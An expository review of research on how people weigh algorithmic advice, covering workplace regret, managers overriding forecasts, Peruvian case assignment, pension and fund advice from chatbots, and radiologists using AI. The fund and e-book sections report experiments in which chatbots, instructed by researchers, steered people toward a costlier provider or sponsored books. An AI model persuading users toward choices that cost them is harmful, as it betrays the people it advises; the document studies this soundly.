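People may also avoid AI because they expect to regret using it if things go wrong. Kornowicz and colleagues asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine they were new at a consulting firm and had to write a market analysis. The employee either used an AI tool such as ChatGPT or asked a senior analyst for help. In every version, the client was unhappy with the report. The researchers varied whether people at the firm usually used AI or consulted an analyst, and whether the employee had seen a manager or colleagues do this.

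The table gives participants' average regret on a five-point scale, combining the versions with a manager and with colleagues.

| Employee's choice | Others usually ask an analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Asked an analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

Participants expressed more regret after using AI than after asking an analyst, even if everyone else at the firm used AI. That norm reduced the gap from 1.13 points to 0.65. Asking an analyst when others used AI added almost no regret, so employees at such a firm may still feel safer asking a person. Whether the norm came from a manager or from colleagues made no reliable difference (p = 0.11).

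The experiment is limited evidence of algorithm aversion. Participants imagined their regret and did not choose a source of advice themselves. Many explained their regret by writing that an expert would have produced better work. If they thought a senior analyst was more capable than ChatGPT, their regret reflects a judgment about quality and not necessarily a bias against algorithms.

Some participants also shifted the blame to the analyst, especially if the employee had asked an analyst when others used AI. An employee who worries about her reputation may therefore have reason to ask a person even if she thinks the AI is slightly more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues would count the same choice as a mistake in their experiments, where the only penalty for a bad forecast was a smaller bonus.

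## Managers who know something the algorithm does not

The forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments worked from the same facts as the model, so they had little to add to its predictions. Managers often have more to add. A shop manager may know that a street festival will double her sales of cold drinks on Saturday, or that half of a shipment arrived damaged. A recruiter may know that an applicant left her last job after a year because the factory closed. If the algorithm's data don't include such facts, the manager has private information and may be right to override the algorithm.

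A manager may also override the algorithm because of a hunch or because a supplier is pressing her to order more. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved on the model's forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but could do harm when they responded to pressure or had the wrong incentives.

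### Naive advice weighting

To benefit from private information, a manager has to rely on the algorithm less when she has some and more when she doesn't. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people instead tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's using the same weight every time, a habit the researchers call naive advice weighting.

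Suppose a bakery manager is deciding how many rolls and bagels to bake for Saturday. The algorithm correctly forecasts ordinary demand of 100 for each, but its data doesn't include a wedding party's order for 80 extra rolls. The manager knows about the order, but she overestimates ordinary demand by 20 for each product. She therefore forecasts 200 rolls and 120 bagels.

| | Rolls (wedding order) | Bagels (no private information) |
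|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's forecast | 200 | 120 |
| Average of the two (weight 0.5) | 150 | 110 |
| Actual demand | 180 | 100 |
| Best weight on the algorithm | 0.2 | 1 |

If the baker gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5 both times, she bakes 30 rolls too few and 10 bagels too many. She relies on the algorithm too much for the rolls and too little for the bagels. No constant weight solves this, because a higher one would improve her bagel forecast but worsen her roll forecast. Someone who discounts all advice would benefit from trusting the algorithm more, but the baker needs to know when to trust it.

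Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Participants showed the expected bias, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61%. The weights they gave the forecasts were not perfectly constant, but Choi and colleagues describe them as responding only weakly to how informative each forecast was.

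In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them, reduced prediction error by 25%. If the baker learns that the algorithm uses past sales and the weather but not advance orders, she can see that she should adjust its forecast for the wedding but not for rain. In Bohlen and colleagues' study, graphs of how a model worked had no reliable effect on accuracy, but the participants were predicting bicycle rentals and probably had little private information to add.

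### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

The third experiment discouraged participants from averaging and encouraged them to depart from the algorithm's forecast only because of their private information. Their error fell by 34%. The baker would start from the algorithm's 100 rolls, add the 80 for the wedding and get 180. She has no private information about the bagels, so she would leave that forecast at 100.

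A firm can build this approach into the question it asks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking only for the adjustment that their private information justifies. In theory, asking for the adjustment gives better predictions because it leaves out the random errors people make when they interpret data the algorithm already has.

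The advantage shrinks if people are also poor at judging their private information, and it disappears if they are perfectly consistent forecasters. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. The baker can easily adjust for the wedding order because she knows its exact size. If she had only heard a rumour that a rival bakery might close, her adjustment could be as unreliable as her forecast.

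Another method also leaves the final calculation to a computer. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* (Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by Flicker that corrects a manager's forecast for bias and converts it into a range of likely demand that the firm can use to decide how much to stock. In eight experiments, the system outperformed both people's own orders and algorithmic benchmarks.

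### Overrides in shops

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

That average combines two opposite effects. Merchants increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a part for a new car model has little sales history, so a merchant who talks to garages may know things that aren't in the data. Once the part has sold for ten years, its sales history probably contains most of what she knows.

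A later experiment at a US chain in the same trade had a more favourable result. According to Caro and colleagues, Kesavan and his co-authors found that letting people adjust the forecasts that went into the inventory algorithm raised profits by an average of 4.92%. The benefit was greatest for products that had high margins, little historical data or a large supplier.

The two experiments differ in what people could change. Someone who adjusts a forecast still lets the algorithm calculate how much stock to hold, while someone who overrides its decision replaces that calculation too. This may explain why one kind of discretion raised profits and the other reduced them, but neither experiment compared the two directly.

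The later study also found that forecast accuracy is not enough to judge an algorithm. A shop may lose more by running out of a high-margin part than by holding a few too many. A manager could therefore make forecasts slightly less accurate and still increase profit, so a firm that scores her only on accuracy might stop her from making useful changes.

At Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, software recommends price cuts for clearance sales. Caro and Gallien (2011) helped develop the pricing process and tested it in a controlled experiment in all of Zara's Belgian and Irish stores. The new process increased clearance revenue by about 6% compared with the previous manual one. The recommendations were therefore a good starting point, though a manager could still have reason to reject some of them.

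In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca examined why managers departed from the recommended prices, using data from seven clearance campaigns in which managers were free to adopt or override them (IESE Business School, 2023). When Zara gave managers revenue feedback that was easier to interpret, those who had ignored the software most began to follow it more (IESE Business School, 2023). Adherence rose only slightly among managers for countries where Zara owned the stores, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. These managers had already begun to consider one of the measures before Zara added it to the software.

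Managers followed the software more often after they were shown revenue differently, which suggests that some of them had been pursuing other goals or had not seen how their prices affected revenue. If they had overridden the software mainly because of what they knew about local customers, the change should have had little effect. But following the software more often doesn't prove that their prices improved, since they may also have given up some good overrides.

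### Overrides in hiring and lending

Hiring managers have more chance to gather private information because they meet the applicants. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The researchers could not observe how rejected applicants would have performed, so they compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average.

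Managers who made more of these exceptions did not have better hires, as they should have if private information had been the main reason for the exceptions. This suggests that many exceptions came from bias or error. Not every exception was necessarily a mistake, and a manager who rarely overruled the test may have chosen those cases well.

Overconfidence may be one cause of such overrides. Caro and colleagues describe an online experiment in which Dargnies and co-authors let 754 managers delegate hiring decisions to an algorithm. When managers got feedback on their own hiring performance, the share who delegated rose from 34% to 50%. Managers who have never seen how their past choices turned out have little basis for deciding when to trust their impressions over a test.

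People can also improve on an algorithm without private information, by spotting its errors. In a field experiment on loan applications, which Caro and colleagues also summarise, Wang and co-authors found that human evaluators and an algorithm did better together than either did alone. This held in all four versions of the experiment, which varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators added the most value when they overrode the algorithm because they noticed contradictions in its assessment.

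### Taking the decision away from managers in Peru

An organization can also find out what its managers contribute by letting an algorithm decide without them. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran such an experiment at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency. OEFA's legal analysts bring charges against firms, assess their responses and propose fines. Once the agency has notified a firm of the charges, it has nine months to finish the case, or up to twelve with an extension. After that, it must drop the case.

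Managers had always chosen which analyst got each case. In 2023, OEFA had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary analysts. It randomly assigned analysts to receive cases from either managers or an algorithm. The final sample contained 39 analysts with 572 cases from managers and 56 analysts with 833 cases from the algorithm.

Of the cases the algorithm assigned, 37.8% finished by the end of the year, compared with 44.1% of those that managers assigned. Ferreira and Cermeño León had predicted that the algorithm would help more cases finish on time. The two groups had different mixes of cases, and after adjusting for the characteristics of cases and analysts, the researchers estimated that the algorithm reduced timely completion by 5.0 percentage points, or about 42 of its 833 cases.

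The estimate is uncertain. With fewer adjustments, it was 4.3 points and could easily be due to chance. When the researchers reassigned the two labels at random 1,000 times, a gap as large as theirs appeared about 7% of the time. They found no difference in fines or appeals, so there is no sign that the managers' analysts finished more cases by doing worse work.

#### What the managers may have known

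Managers knew from daily contact who wrote well, who knew a particular industry and who was reliable under pressure, and they seem to have used some of this knowledge. Among their analysts, those with above-median legal experience were 15 percentage points more likely to receive a complex case than comparable colleagues, compared with only 3 points among the algorithm's analysts. The algorithm's disadvantage also appeared mainly in complex cases, as one would expect if matching them to experienced analysts mattered.

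The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the paper suggests. The larger disadvantage in complex cases was only marginally significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Experienced analysts were also no more likely than others to finish their cases on time once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Experience may help only with complex cases, or the managers may have relied on something the agency's records do not include.

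The algorithm was also a weak benchmark. Within each industry, it shuffled the cases at random, divided them evenly among analysts, and then selected those each analyst should have time to finish. It did this 100 times, and OEFA used the assignment with the most cases scheduled to finish by the end of the year. The algorithm accounted for how long a complex case should take, but not for who would handle it best. OEFA had not yet hired 34 of the 104 analysts when it ran the algorithm. The experiment therefore compares managers with something close to random matching, and an algorithm that used each analyst's past performance might do better.

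Two features of the experiment may have favoured the managers. They had fewer analysts to assign than usual, so they could give each one more thought. OEFA also cancelled some of the planned lists of cases before the work began, leaving 39 of the managers' 46 lists but 56 of the algorithm's 58. If the cancelled lists were meant for weaker analysts, the managers' results would look better than they should. The remaining groups were similar in age, experience at the agency and difficulty of cases, which makes a large distortion less likely.

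No manager in the experiment saw the algorithm's list and rejected it, so the result measures the value of managers' discretion but not the value of overriding the algorithm. A manager who could swap a few cases on the algorithm's list might keep its balanced workloads and still send the hardest cases to the right people. Ferreira and Cermeño León recommend testing this arrangement.

#### Suggested dates

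The experiment did include one form of advice, a completion date that the algorithm calculated for every case and OEFA showed to analysts for a random selection of cases. Analysts could ignore the dates, but their completion rate was about 4 percentage points higher for cases that displayed one. This effect was also only marginally significant.

The researchers conclude that the dates helped only when managers had assigned the cases. Showing a date increased timely completion by 5.3 points in that group, compared with 0.5 points when the algorithm had assigned them. But the difference between these effects could easily be due to chance, so the conclusion is premature.

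Analysts may also have finished dated cases sooner by postponing the others. To check, the researchers compared analysts who saw dates on all of their cases with analysts who saw them on half. OEFA had assigned analysts to these two conditions at random only in the algorithm's group, where those with more dated cases did not finish detectably more cases overall. In the managers' group, analysts with more dated cases did finish more, but the managers had chosen those analysts and may have picked their best.

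### How to find out whether overrides help

Organisations usually see only the result of the option they chose. If Zara cuts the price of a coat by 40%, it never learns what the coat would have earned at 30% off. Judges' bail decisions present the same problem, and Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed new statistical methods to address it in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

Forecasts can be harder to check than they seem. A firm can compare both the manager's number and the algorithm's with actual sales, but sales can depend on how much the manager stocks. Suppose the algorithm predicts demand for 100 cold drinks on the day of the street festival, the manager stocks 100, and they sell out by noon. The sales record shows 100, so the algorithm appears to have been exactly right, even if another 100 customers left with nothing.

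Comparing decisions that managers overrode with those they accepted is also misleading, because managers may step in mainly when a product is new and hard to predict. If their forecasts miss by an average of 40 units in those cases and the algorithm's miss by 15 in the rest, the overrides look harmful. But the algorithm might have missed by 60 on the new products, in which case the overrides helped.

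A firm can solve this problem by carrying out only a random half of the overrides that managers request. Because managers wanted to change the decision in both halves, the cases should be alike on average, and any difference in profit shows what the overrides were worth. If orders earned an average of $52 when the firm accepted the override and $50 when it kept the algorithm's decision, overriding added $2 an order. The firm should also measure new and mature products separately, since the car-parts merchants were good at one and poor at the other.

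Recording a reason for each override would make the results more useful. If overrides based on a customer's advance order increase profit and those based on a general feeling reduce it, the firm can discourage only the overrides based on feeling. It could also add advance orders to the algorithm's data so that managers would no longer need to correct for them.

Managers may respond badly if they know that the firm will ignore half of their requests. Some may stop making them, and others may exaggerate to be heard. Ignoring only a small random share would reduce this problem, but the test would take longer to give a clear answer. With stock orders, such a test usually costs little. Where a wrong decision could deprive someone of a job, an organisation may have to settle for a weaker comparison, such as Hoffman, Kahn and Li's between managers who often overruled the hiring test and those who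 seldom did.

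## Savers who take investment advice from a chatbot

Advice can change how people invest without anyone being able to tell whether it helped them. Someone who moves her pension into riskier funds may wait twenty years to see the result, and even then it may be due to luck. A shop manager who overrides a sales forecast, by comparison, finds out within weeks how much she sold. The saver also knows how much risk she is willing to bear, which her adviser may not.

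### Two portfolios for the same pension

Choi and colleagues ran an experiment with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who chose the investments for their own workplace pensions. The employees used a table of past returns and risk to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, once before seeing an AI's portfolio and once after. They received a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (a little over $20), depending on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation that ran until age 60.

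The two recommendations came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were leading OpenAI models when the experiment ran in spring 2024. The researchers gave each model the same request 100 times and used its most frequent answer. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio had 60% of the money in high-risk products, while GPT-4o's had 20%. Participants knew that an AI had produced the portfolio they saw, but not which model.

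On the researchers' line between the two portfolios, the conservative recommendation is at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. With only two products, a saver's position is simple to calculate. If the conservative recommendation is 20% shares and the aggressive one is 60%, a saver who chooses 35% is at (35 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.375. With eleven products, the formula is

position = Σ(aᵢ − cᵢ)(pᵢ − cᵢ) / Σ(aᵢ − cᵢ)²

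where aᵢ, cᵢ and pᵢ are the shares of product i in the aggressive recommendation, the conservative one and the saver's portfolio. Products on which the recommendations differ most count the most. A saver can also fall outside the range. Someone who put everything into the safest product would be at −0.44.

Pass-through is the difference between the two groups' average positions. For example, if savers who saw the aggressive portfolio averaged 0.55 and those who saw the conservative one averaged 0.18, pass-through would be 0.37, or 37%. The researchers found a pass-through of 37%, with a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points either way. Savers who saw the aggressive portfolio put about 14 percentage points more into high-risk products than the others did, compared with the 40-point gap there would have been if everyone had copied the advice.

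Most people used the advice, but only in part. Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation, covering about half the distance on average. Counting those who changed nothing as zero, the average weight on the advice was 41%, close to the 39% that people typically give to advice from other people.

Some participants overrated their own portfolios. About 27% believed that theirs offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, which was true of only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved 14% of the way to the AI's recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about these beliefs after the final choice, so some people may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

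Half of the participants also saw a paragraph explaining the recommended portfolio. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Judging by the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 20 points, so explanations may still help.

### More risk, but no better performance

Savers who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up with an expected return 1.2 percentage points higher and volatility 2.1 points higher than those who saw the conservative one. The two groups' Sharpe ratios, which measure expected return above the safe rate per unit of volatility, did not differ detectably.

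Savers would not necessarily have been better off following the advice more closely. If everyone had copied it, half of them would have held much riskier portfolios than the other half only because the researchers had assigned them a different model. It is also unclear which recommendation was better. The conservative one had the higher Sharpe ratio if the products' returns were uncorrelated, but the riskier one did if the returns were modestly correlated. The 63% of the difference between the recommendations that did not carry over to savers' portfolios is therefore not evidence that savers followed the advice too little.

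The experiment also had no group that revised without advice, so it can't show whether seeing either portfolio was better than just thinking again. The 37% applies to two particular portfolios from 2024. Newer models may recommend something else, and savers who have since become used to chatbots may follow their advice more or less closely.

### A banker beside the AI

Everyone in the pension experiment got advice from an AI, so the experiment could not show whether they would have followed a person more closely. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with customers at two branches of a German savings bank. *Management Science* published the study in 2026, but the experiment took place in autumn 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

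The 130 customers in the analysis decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten personal loans. They then saw a recommendation and a risk rating for each loan and decided again. Some customers got this advice from a machine-learning model, and others got it from a banker who had seen the model's risk ratings. Both sources were right about seven of the ten loans. At least one in ten customers would be paid according to one of their decisions.

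After adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the researchers found that final decisions matched the banker's advice 15.5 percentage points more often than the AI's. On the four loans where the two gave identical advice, customers followed the banker 79% of the time and the AI 68%. A third group, who did not know the banker had used AI, followed her advice about as often. The banker's involvement therefore seems to have mattered more than the combination of banker and AI.

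In a follow-up experiment, 87 people recruited online received identical advice from either a banker or an AI and read that it was right about 70% of the time. They followed the banker 71% of the time and the AI 65% (p = 0.08). After adjustments, the gap widened to 7 points and was statistically significant. They had not expected bankers to be especially accurate, guessing on average that one would be right less than 70% of the time. People who reported more emotional trust in their adviser followed the advice more, which suggests that a banker's involvement was reassuring. But they rated their trust after deciding, so the ratings may partly reflect how much of the advice they had taken.

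This counts as algorithm aversion, since the two sources were equally accurate. It also seems to have cost the bank's customers money. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were 45% higher with the banker, but customers did not end up with 45% more euros. The estimate is based on the logarithm of payoffs, which gives great weight to loans that lost nearly everything.

Aversion to AI advice may not be typical today. In a paper on chatbots and investing, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg describe a 2025 experiment by Merkle in which people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional.

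### A chatbot that promotes the better or the worse fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which advice could clearly help or harm. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 were investors and the rest played advisers or banks.

In each of six periods, investors received 100 units of experimental money and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

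Which provider is better depends on the amount invested. If an investor puts in 50 units, provider A invests 48 and she keeps 91% of the result, or 43.7 units before any growth. Provider B invests 44 and she keeps 97%, or 42.7 units. If she puts in 100, B is better, by 91.2 to 89.2. Growth multiplies both figures equally, so the ranking is the same however the index performs. A is better up to 66 units and B from 67. Investors chose the amount before the provider, so each had one right choice of provider, whatever her attitude to risk.

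Some investors could chat with an adviser, either a person or a chatbot, before choosing a provider. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which identified the better provider 99% of the time when asked neutrally, but the researchers instructed it to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor picked the provider they were assigned to promote.

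Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. The table shows how many did so after talking to each kind of adviser.

| Adviser | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral description | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Following the bad advice was a clear case of over-reliance, because investors could have worked out from the fees that it was wrong.

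Both chatbots influenced choices more than untrained people did. The evidence that they also influence choices more than professionals do is weaker, because only 200 investors spoke to someone who reported working as a financial adviser. The chatbots led these advisers by 6.4 points when promoting the better provider, which is only marginally significant, and by 3.6 points when promoting the worse one, which could easily be chance.

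Investors had little reason to check what they were told. Under the paper's payment formula, choosing the worse provider cost someone who invested 100 units about 6 pence on average, and the average cost never exceeded about 9 pence. An annual fee on a real pension can cost thousands, so real savers may check more carefully. But they may also face more complicated fees, and they won't see them side by side on one screen.

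Even investors who did well without advice were easy to mislead. Among those for whom B was better, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but only about 48% did so after a chatbot promoted A. The University of Bayreuth's press release about the study, *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), concludes that AI can mislead financially capable people. These investors did score higher on financial literacy, but many of them may have been right by luck. Among investors for whom A was better, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice, and the other 72% chose B. Most people in both groups may have picked the lower percentage fee, as Greubel and colleagues acknowledge. A rule of thumb like this is hard to defend when a chatbot gives a reason to do the opposite.

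### Telling savers about the bank's interest

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank could earn a bonus depending on which provider they chose. Another participant played the bank and received any bonus. Knowing about the bonus had no detectable effect, although the researchers had expected it to make investors more sceptical. Judging by the standard errors, it could have protected up to about 9 in 100 investors from the worse provider, far fewer than the chatbot misled.

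However, the disclosure left out how large the bonus was and which choice would trigger it. An investor might guess that the chatbot would recommend whichever provider paid the bank, but she wouldn't know whether that provider was bad for her. A warning that the bank earns more from provider A, and that A would cost her more, might work better. The experiment also introduced the bank's name and its financial interest together, so any trust people had in a bank could have offset their suspicion.

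More explicit labels have also failed in a different kind of purchase. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine, barely above the 20% expected by chance, and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot that promoted those books. Labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. The people who chose a sponsored book did not necessarily make a mistake, though, because it may be as enjoyable as any other.

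If disclosure doesn't protect savers, a regulator can restrict the advice itself. Greubel and colleagues propose that firms not recommend a product when an equivalent one always leaves the customer better off, unless they document a reason specific to that customer. This rule would apply to recommendations of the worse provider in their experiment, but not to the choice between the two Korean pension portfolios, because neither was better in every respect.

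### A number or a conversation

The savers in South Korea kept most of their own opinion when they saw a column of percentages, while most of the investors who chatted with an AI did what it recommended. People may be more willing to follow advice given in conversation than advice shown as numbers. A plausible explanation comes from Yaniv's account, in which people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. A chatbot gives its reasons and can answer objections, so the saver's own view would lose that advantage.

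But the contrast is smaller than it looks. Both experiments randomly gave people opposing advice, so the gap between the table's two columns is the fund experiment's version of pass-through. That gap was 53 points for the neutral chatbot and 55 for the bank's, compared with 37% for the pension portfolios. It was only 31 points for untrained human advisers, who also chatted with investors, so conversation alone does not guarantee more influence than a table of numbers.

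Investors most often sent just one message, and they sent about as many to human advisers as to chatbots. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbots' arguments as more persuasive, giving them 6.2 out of 9 compared with 4.7 for the humans'. These ratings accounted for much of the chatbots' lead. A model may favour its own style of writing, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from a different company, gave similar results.

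The tasks differed in other ways that could explain the gap. A saver who is unsure about a portfolio can move halfway toward it, but an investor has to choose one provider or the other. An investor who can't tell which fees are lower also has good reason to defer to an adviser. A saver who dislikes risk may sensibly decide not to copy an aggressive portfolio.

None of the three financial experiments separates the effect of the numbers from the effect of the conversation. The pension experiment added a written rationale to the numbers, but savers could not reply to it. The savings-bank experiment changed who gave the advice but not the format. In the fund experiment, every adviser held a conversation, and investors always knew whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The e-book experiment comes closest because it compared a chatbot with a search engine, but the chatbot promoted some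 of the books, while the search engine only listed them.

To test this directly, researchers could recommend the same provider to all investors in one of three forms: a single line, a written explanation, or a chat in which they could ask questions. If the written explanation persuaded investors as well as the chat did, the chatbot's influence would come from its arguments, and a bank could achieve the same effect with a well-written leaflet.

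## Clinicians who receive a second opinion from AI

When a clinician follows bad advice, the patient suffers, whereas a saver who follows bad advice from a chatbot loses her own money. Like the shop managers, clinicians often have information the software lacks. For example, a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray could be pus from pneumonia or blood from a tumour, and knowing whether the patient has a cough helps to tell which.

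In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists combined such knowledge with an AI's predictions. The paper first circulated in July 2023, and the August 2026 version reaches the same main conclusion.

### Chest X-rays read with and without AI

The radiologists assessed past patients from Stanford's hospitals. For each abnormality, they used a slider to report the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

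Some radiologists read different patients in each condition. Others read the same patients with and without AI, which let the researchers see how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray. One of these groups waited at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier prediction.

The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The radiologists knew that it used only the image, and they studied fifty examples of its predictions before they started.

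Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured the accuracy of each answer by how closely it agreed with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had seen both the X-ray and the patient's history. The main results cover two broad categories, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

The AI scored 0.85 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of a radiologist's opinion with the AI's would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

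Showing the clinicians the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their estimates were 18% closer to the predictions when they could see them, so they had not ignored the AI. Only 16% thought it was inaccurate, and offering a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference to the results. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a very low probability of an abnormality and did harm when they gave an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but made those who had confidently ruled out an abnormality less accurate.

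### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with two errors. Their model describes a radiologist's final opinion in terms of odds, so that a probability of 30% becomes 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely the AI is to make its prediction if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1 and would judge the strength of the AI's evidence in light of what she had already seen on the X-ray.

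The first error is to give the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They estimate b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. (Because b applies to the logarithm of the odds, it is not the same as the weight on advice in other experiments.)

The second error is to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it is based on the same image the clinician has read. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow raises her estimate to 30%. The AI's prediction is also 30%. If it is based only on the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%.

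But the AI's 30% is well above the 10% she would expect for a typical patient. If she treats it as separate evidence, it looks like a good reason to raise her estimate.

| How she treats the AI's 30% | Her final estimate |
|---|---|
| As the same evidence she has already used | 30% |
| As separate evidence, with full weight (b = d = 1) | 62% |
| As separate evidence, with the estimated weights | 40% |

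The difference between 30% and 40% can change whether the patient gets follow-up. The typical radiologist in the experiment acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed abnormality, which means recommending follow-up whenever the probability of an abnormality is above one in three. On her own, the radiologist in the example would correctly have recommended no follow-up. After seeing the AI's prediction, she orders an unnecessary one, even though the AI's estimate was reasonable and she gave it little weight.

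A radiologist can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. If the AI usually gives a figure well above 30% when such a shadow is a real abnormality, she should lower her estimate when it gives 30%, but she may raise it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own would point radiologists the wrong way in 22.5% of their assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction increased their error. Their error fell in the quarter of cases where the researchers' model predicts a clear benefit, and rose slightly in the remaining half, where it predicts that radiologists might overreact.

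Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused this harm by itself. A radiologist who makes only that error adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, so she still does at least as well as she would without help. As the table shows, giving the AI too little weight also limits the damage from counting evidence twice. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire unless they also learn to consider what information the AI used that they did not.

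The two errors are the researchers' interpretation of the data, and they did not preregister this part of the analysis. The model with both errors fit the data clearly better than the alternatives they tested, but it does not show whether the errors come from poor reasoning about probabilities or a mistaken idea of how the AI works. The model also describes a typical radiologist, but 48% of radiologists improved on average with the AI's help.

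### When one reader is better than two

If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, a hospital could let the AI decide the clearest cases and show its predictions to a radiologist in the rest. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what a hospital should do given how radiologists actually behave.

When the AI predicted with high confidence that there was no abnormality, its advice made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, and seeing the prediction made them less accurate. In most cases, it was best to have either the radiologist or the AI decide alone.

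The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a missed abnormality. The researchers calculated it for cloudy patches in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. If a missed abnormality costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to about half, and most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case, the most accurate division would reduce costly errors and save $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

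This would be harder in a hospital than the calculation suggests. The calculation covers one abnormality at a time, but the AI may make a confident prediction about a patient's heart and an uncertain one about the lungs. A radiologist who knows that the AI sends her only the difficult X-rays may also start to read them differently. And regulators have mostly approved such software to support clinicians, not to decide alone.

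### Whether other radiologists do better

People also gave AI too little weight in other experiments. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the AI gave its recommendation in words instead of as a probability, and participants still held on to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

Radiologists did not benefit from AI in the chest X-ray experiment, but AI does help in some other kinds of radiology. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports that radiologists assessed brain tumours more accurately with AI support, and that the AI also became more accurate with support from radiologists.

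Behaviour may also change with long use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied the everyday clinical use of an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Disagreement between radiologists and the AI fell sharply after the AI was introduced, then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, but they may also have begun to follow it without enough checking (automation bias), and the fall in disagreement alone can't show which.

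Agarwal and colleagues report that, in later analyses of their data, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained from the AI. Radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more, which makes sense if the benefit depends mainly on knowing when to defer to the AI.

### Physicians with a language model

Unlike CheXpert, a language model can read a patient's history and explain its reasoning. But in an early randomised trial, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 did little better than those without it, while the model alone scored higher.

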